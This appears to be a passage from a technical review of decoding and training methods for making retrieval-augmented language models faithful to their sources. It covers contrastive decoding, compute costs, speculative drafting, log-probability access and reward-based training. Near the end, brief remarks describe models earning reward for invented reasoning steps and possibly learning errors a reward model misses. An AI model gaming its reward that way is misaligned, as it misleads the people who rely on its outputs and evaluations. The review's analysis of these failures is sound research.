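On four ordinary question sets, including Natural Questions and PopQA, the differences were much smaller. Context-aware decoding stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary decoding in all 24 comparisons. This may be partly because Li and colleagues set its contrast strength to 0.2, well below the 0.5 and 1 that its inventors used. Dual-confidence decoding gained 0 to 1.7 points on these sets.

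To find the source of the gains, Li and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested Qwen3.5-2B on DRQA again.

| Version | Five documents | Ten documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 16.7% | 12.1% |
| Document-level confidence only | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| Both confidences, ε fixed at 1 | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Two documents chosen at random | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| Token-level confidence only | 10.4% | 7.6% |
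| Ordinary decoding | 11.4% | 7.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the yes-or-no question. Without it, the results are within about a point of ordinary decoding. Nearly equal token-level confidences would explain this, because ε would then be close to zero and the contrast would almost disappear. Li and colleagues instead attribute it to misleading documents, which can also produce confident predictions. Both explanations may be true.

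These tests lack a useful control. A system could score the documents with the same yes-or-no question, keep only the highest-scoring one and generate the answer from it with ordinary decoding. If that worked as well, the contrast would be unnecessary.

### Why accuracy stays so low

Even the best result, 21.5%, is lower than one might expect from guessing. In a set of five documents, three offer an answer to the question, so picking one of those three at random would give the correct one a third of the time. In a set of ten, random picking would succeed a fifth of the time, but the best method scored 13.0%. Choosing the wrong document therefore can't be the only problem, unless the models choose wrong documents more often than chance would.

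Some of the failures come from how cautious answers are scored. One question asks how an employee responded to a simulated phishing attack in March 2025. With ordinary decoding, Qwen3.5-2B began by noting that the documents disagreed about the date. Li and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each answer, so this counted as wrong. Dual-confidence decoding produced a direct answer, which counted as correct. A user might well prefer to hear about the disagreement, particularly when the model has no good way to resolve it. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from choosing better documents and how much from answering directly more often.

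Documents can also disagree when all of them are correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, so a good answer gives both years and leaves out 1998, which appears in a false document. A method that increases the influence of a single document could easily drop one of the valid answers.

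Wang and colleagues, who also developed AdaCAD, handle conflicting documents without changing the logits. They assign each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies can revise theirs over several rounds. With GPT-4o mini, this method scored 11.5 points higher on ambiguous questions than putting all the documents in one prompt. On a harder set of 500 questions that combines ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones, the best existing method reached only 32.6%, even with a model as large as Llama-3.3-70B.

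The decoding methods have had no such test. Li and colleagues used models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion. Stronger models may need less help, at least when the documents carry clear dates. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, such as one from before an athlete changed teams and one from after. Each version had a revision date and a collection date. The collection date is the day someone fetched the copy, and it does not indicate how current the text is.

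The questions were about a day when the newer version was already available. In one condition, the newer version was labeled with that day as its collection date, and the older version with the day after. Swapping the two dates lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, mostly because it gave the outdated answer. Telling the models to ignore collection dates hardly helped.

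The same swap changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points. On 128 invented records, both models answered every question correctly at their high-effort setting, whichever version had the matching date. These results suggest that leading models can already resolve a simple conflict between an old version and a new one, although the prompts were simpler than DRQA's, with two short texts and no false documents.

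For weaker models, a program can remove this kind of conflict before the documents reach the model. Oh and colleagues supplied only the latest version available on the date in the question, which raised the five open models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points on questions about the earlier of two dates. The program must be able to identify the texts as versions of the same page, and it can leave out a correction published after that date. The rule also doesn't help when two unrelated documents from the same week give different figures.

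## Computing cost, access to probabilities, and alternatives

Every contrastive method needs at least one extra prediction per token, but the computation this requires varies widely. Running the model once per document, as dual-confidence decoding does, requires the most.

| Method | What runs for each new token | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large model against small model | Both models, once each | A small model with the same vocabulary |
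| DoLa | One model once, with early exits | Access to the model's inner layers |
| Context-aware decoding | One model twice, with and without the document | None |
| Contrast with an unrelated passage or altered instruction | One model twice, with a passage both times | None |
| Dual-confidence decoding, ten documents | One model eleven times | A yes-or-no question about each document beforehand |

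A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur model adds about 2% to the computation of LLaMA-65B. DoLa slowed the four LLaMA models by only 1–8%.

### Operations, tokens and seconds

For context-aware decoding, Xu gives the number of operations as

ordinary decoding: 2N × (c + x + y)

context-aware decoding: 2N × (c + 2x + 2y)

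where N is the number of parameters, and c, x and y are the numbers of tokens in the document, the request and the reply. The model reads the document only once, because the second run leaves it out. With an article of 1,000 tokens, a request of 10 and a summary of 90, the total rises from 1,100 tokens to 1,200, or 9%.

The increase in running time was much larger. On CNN/DailyMail, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token with ordinary decoding and 0.077 with the contrast, so a 90-token summary would take 6.9 seconds instead of 3.8. A graphics processor can process a whole article in parallel, but it has to generate the summary one token at a time, loading the model's parameters from memory for each token. Xu ran the two passes one after the other, which nearly doubled the time generation took. Running them together as a batch would save time but use more memory.

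Lee and colleagues counted all the tokens that each method processed, including prompts, relative to plain sampling.

| Method | Relative token count |
| --- | --- |
| Strict prompt | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 1.71 |
| Contrast with an unrelated passage | 2.00 |
| Contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage | 2.01 |
| Majority vote among three sampled answers | 3.00 |

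The methods with a count of about 2 put a passage in both prompts. The majority vote used the most computation of any method in the table and raised the average score by only about 0.2 points, presumably because a model that assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer usually gives that answer again.

Although Accept-or-Repair processed far more tokens than context-aware decoding, it took about the same time. With Qwen3-8B, it took 1.30 times as long as sampling, compared with 1.32 times for context-aware decoding. Many of Accept-or-Repair's extra tokens come from rereading the passage, which is fast. It also returned 82–86% of its first answers on ordinary passages without generating anything else. But Lee and colleagues measured the time only on ordinary passages, while the token counts include counterfactual passages, where the method attempts more repairs and would probably be slower.

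Their slowdown of 1.32 for context-aware decoding is also well below Xu's 1.83. The answers in this test were only a few words long, so reading the passage probably took a larger share of the time.

No-Worse decoding mostly chooses between the two ordinary predictions, but it has to compute both first. In Tao and Agrawal's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, generating each token of a short answer took 88–99% as long as with the contrastive method it was built on. For longer answers, the two methods took about the same time per token.

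The amount of computation rises faster with several documents. With ten documents of 150 tokens each, a request of 40 tokens and an answer of 10, ordinary decoding processes 1,550 tokens. Dual-confidence decoding also processes each document separately to generate the answer, which brings the total to 3,550. If it processes every document again for the yes-or-no question, the total is about 5,500, or 3.5 times as many as ordinary decoding.

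### Looking up stored predictions

Another option is to compute some predictions in advance. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, start with as few as ten questions with verified answers. They slide a window of eight tokens along each answer and store the window's embedding with the model's logits for the next token. During decoding, the program finds stored windows similar to the last eight tokens, averages their logits and adds a fraction of the result to the current logits.

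Each lookup took 4.6 to 4.9 milliseconds, far less time than running the model again. The combined score for truth and informativeness, averaged over four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, rose by about 2.9 points on TruthfulQA and 1.3 on WikiQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Ten examples can hardly contain the facts needed for hundreds of new questions, so the method may mainly teach the model the style of a careful answer.

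In the same study, context-aware decoding raised the share of summaries that a model judge labelled as hallucinated for all four models on 500 summarisation tasks. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose from 7.0% to 10.6%, but some of the other increases amount to only a few summaries.

### Using the amateur to save time

A small amateur can also make decoding faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This saves time because a large model can check four tokens almost as quickly as it can write one. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, use the same small model for the draft and the contrast:

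1. The amateur drafts four tokens.
2. The expert processes all four in one pass, which gives its prediction at each position.
3. The program combines the two models' predictions into the contrastive distribution.
4. It checks the drafted tokens in order and keeps each one with probability p_contrast / p_amateur, or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
5. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p_contrast − p_amateur).
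6. If it keeps all four tokens, it draws a fifth from the contrastive distribution, which requires one more run of the amateur.

In the earlier worked example, the amateur gave token A a probability of 0.60 and token C 0.02, while the contrast at α = 1 gave A 29% and C 50%. The program keeps a drafted A about 48% of the time, so A appears in the output with a probability of 0.60 × 0.48, or 29%. When the program rejects a token in this example, it always substitutes C, the only token with a higher probability under the contrast than under the amateur. The output therefore follows the contrastive distribution exactly, and drafting changes only the speed.

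The expected speedup over running the expert alone is

(1 − λ⁵) / [(1 − λ) × (1 + 4r + rλ⁴)]

where λ is the chance of keeping a drafted token and r is the time for one run of the amateur divided by the time for one run of the expert. The numerator and the factor (1 − λ) give the average number of tokens produced per round, and the last factor is the time each round takes.

For the GSM8K mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, a speedup of 3.32 with a 7-billion-parameter amateur and a 70-billion-parameter expert. They assumed r = 0.05, which implies that the program kept about 90% of the drafted tokens (λ ≈ 0.9). With r = 0.1, the ratio of the models' sizes, the speedup would be about 2.8. If λ fell to 0.5 and r rose to 0.25, it would be 0.96, slightly slower than the expert alone. Yuan and colleagues warn that slow switching between the two models could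 also cause a slowdown, even when the program keeps most of the draft.

The amateur model's two roles conflict somewhat, since a good draft agrees with the final output and a useful contrast changes it. In the paper's printed example, the method mostly replaced the amateur's numbers, operations, names and first words of sentences, and kept the easier tokens in between. Contrastive decoding scored 64.9% on GSM8K with or without drafting, compared with 64.2% for the expert alone. None of the paper's four benchmarks was a dedicated test of factual accuracy.

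The trick doesn't work directly with context-aware decoding, because the amateur is the same model as the expert and takes nearly as long to run. A separate small model would have to write the draft.

### What closed models reveal

A contrastive method requires the logits of every candidate token from both runs, as well as control over which token comes next. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has access to both. Xu, for example, released code built on the open-source libraries of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Users of a closed model, however, send text to an interface and get text back, sometimes with log-probabilities ("logprobs") for the most likely tokens.

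A short list of probabilities is a poor substitute for the full set. A developer could request one token at a time, with and without the document, and compare the two lists, but a 100-token answer would require 200 requests. The tokens that the contrast raises most are also very unlikely without the document, so they may be missing from the list produced without it, and the ratio of their two probabilities would then be unknown.

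OpenAI's interface can return up to 20 alternatives per token, but not with every model. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for settings can vary, particularly with newer reasoning models. Users in a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on some of these models.

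Google has reduced access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. Someone replied that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this was intentional.

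In 2025, Anthropic listed the log-probability setting as "ignored" in the documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface. This does not show whether GPT-6 or Gemini 4 return log-probabilities.

Hosting services for open models can give developers more access to token probabilities. A reference page from LangChain, which makes software for building language model applications, describes a setting for the hosting service Fireworks that returns a chosen number of top log-probabilities for each token. That still isn't the full distribution, so a developer who wants exact contrastive decoding should plan to run the model directly.

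Providers have full access to their own models and could use contrastive decoding without customers being able to tell. Yuan and colleagues say their method would be easy to deploy in real services, but they report only benchmark tests.

### Training for faithfulness

With training, most of the computation happens before anyone uses the model. The finished model runs only once per token, and users of a closed model benefit without seeing its probabilities.

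One approach is to train the model on preferences between good and bad outputs. For a news article, the training might pair a faithful summary with one that adds a false cause, and make the faithful summary more probable relative to the other. In *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024) train models to separate their tendency to write faithful content from their tendency to write false content. They add a training step that uses probes to help the model tell the two apart, and report significantly more reliable summaries. Unlike contrastive decoding, this method changes the model's parameters and keeps the decoding rule the same.

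Feng and colleagues observe that large language models make fewer silly mistakes than earlier summarisers but more sophisticated ones, such as inventing a causal link or overgeneralising. Training examples can target such errors directly, whereas a decoding rule can detect them only as small shifts in the probabilities of individual tokens.

Reinforcement learning can reward faithfulness without a reference answer for each question. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards answers that a model judges to be supported by the context, even if they seem false. Combining this reward with one for correct answers improved results on FaithEval, where models score higher by following false passages, even though the training data came from other tasks. Average accuracy was slightly lower than with the correctness reward alone.

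*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer increased unsupported reasoning in replies whose final answers were correct. This makes sense because a model that reaches the right answer through an invented step still gets the full reward. Scoring individual steps made the reasoning of small models more faithful, but it isn't clear whether it would do the same for larger ones.

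Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured gain in *HARPO*. They trained a reward model to judge both faithfulness and writing quality, and gave credit for good writing only when the reward model found no hallucination, to keep the language model from earning rewards for fluent inventions. Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions that require several retrieved documents, fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and its creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%.

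That drop is hard to interpret because the same reward model provided the training signal and measured the result. On RAGTruth, a separate test of hallucination detection, the reward model had an F1 of 78.08%. It would get this score, for instance, if it detected 78% of the faulty replies and 22% of its warnings were false alarms. Training against it may also train a model to produce errors that the reward model doesn't detect. The result would be much more convincing if an independent detector or human raters confirmed it.

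### Checking the answer afterwards

A system can also check an answer against its sources after generating it and revise only the parts that fail. Experiments by Lee and colleagues show how much the results depend on the check. They used several criteria to choose which answers to replace with ones from context-aware decoding. They replaced the same number of answers under each selective criterion, so only the choice of answers differed. The table gives the gain over plain sampling, averaged over NQ-Swap and ordinary passages.

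| Answers replaced | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| All of them | 1.7 |
| Those the model doubts when asked to check itself | 1.4 |
| Those that a separate model finds unsupported | 1.7 |
| Those with the lowest probability | 2.2 |
| Those whose words are missing from the passage | 3.6 |

Asking the model to check itself did slightly worse than replacing every answer. Simple word matching did best on these short answers, but summaries need something closer to Harary and colleagues' trained checker.

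Accept-or-Repair also works without contrastive decoding if it samples its repairs from the strict prompt. This version uses 1.56 times as many tokens as plain sampling. For free-form questions, it needs only the text of the answers, so it would work with a closed model. For multiple-choice questions, it also blocks certain option letters, which requires some control over the tokens. On NQ-Swap, it gained 4.2 points over sampling, compared with 8.3 with contrastive repairs.
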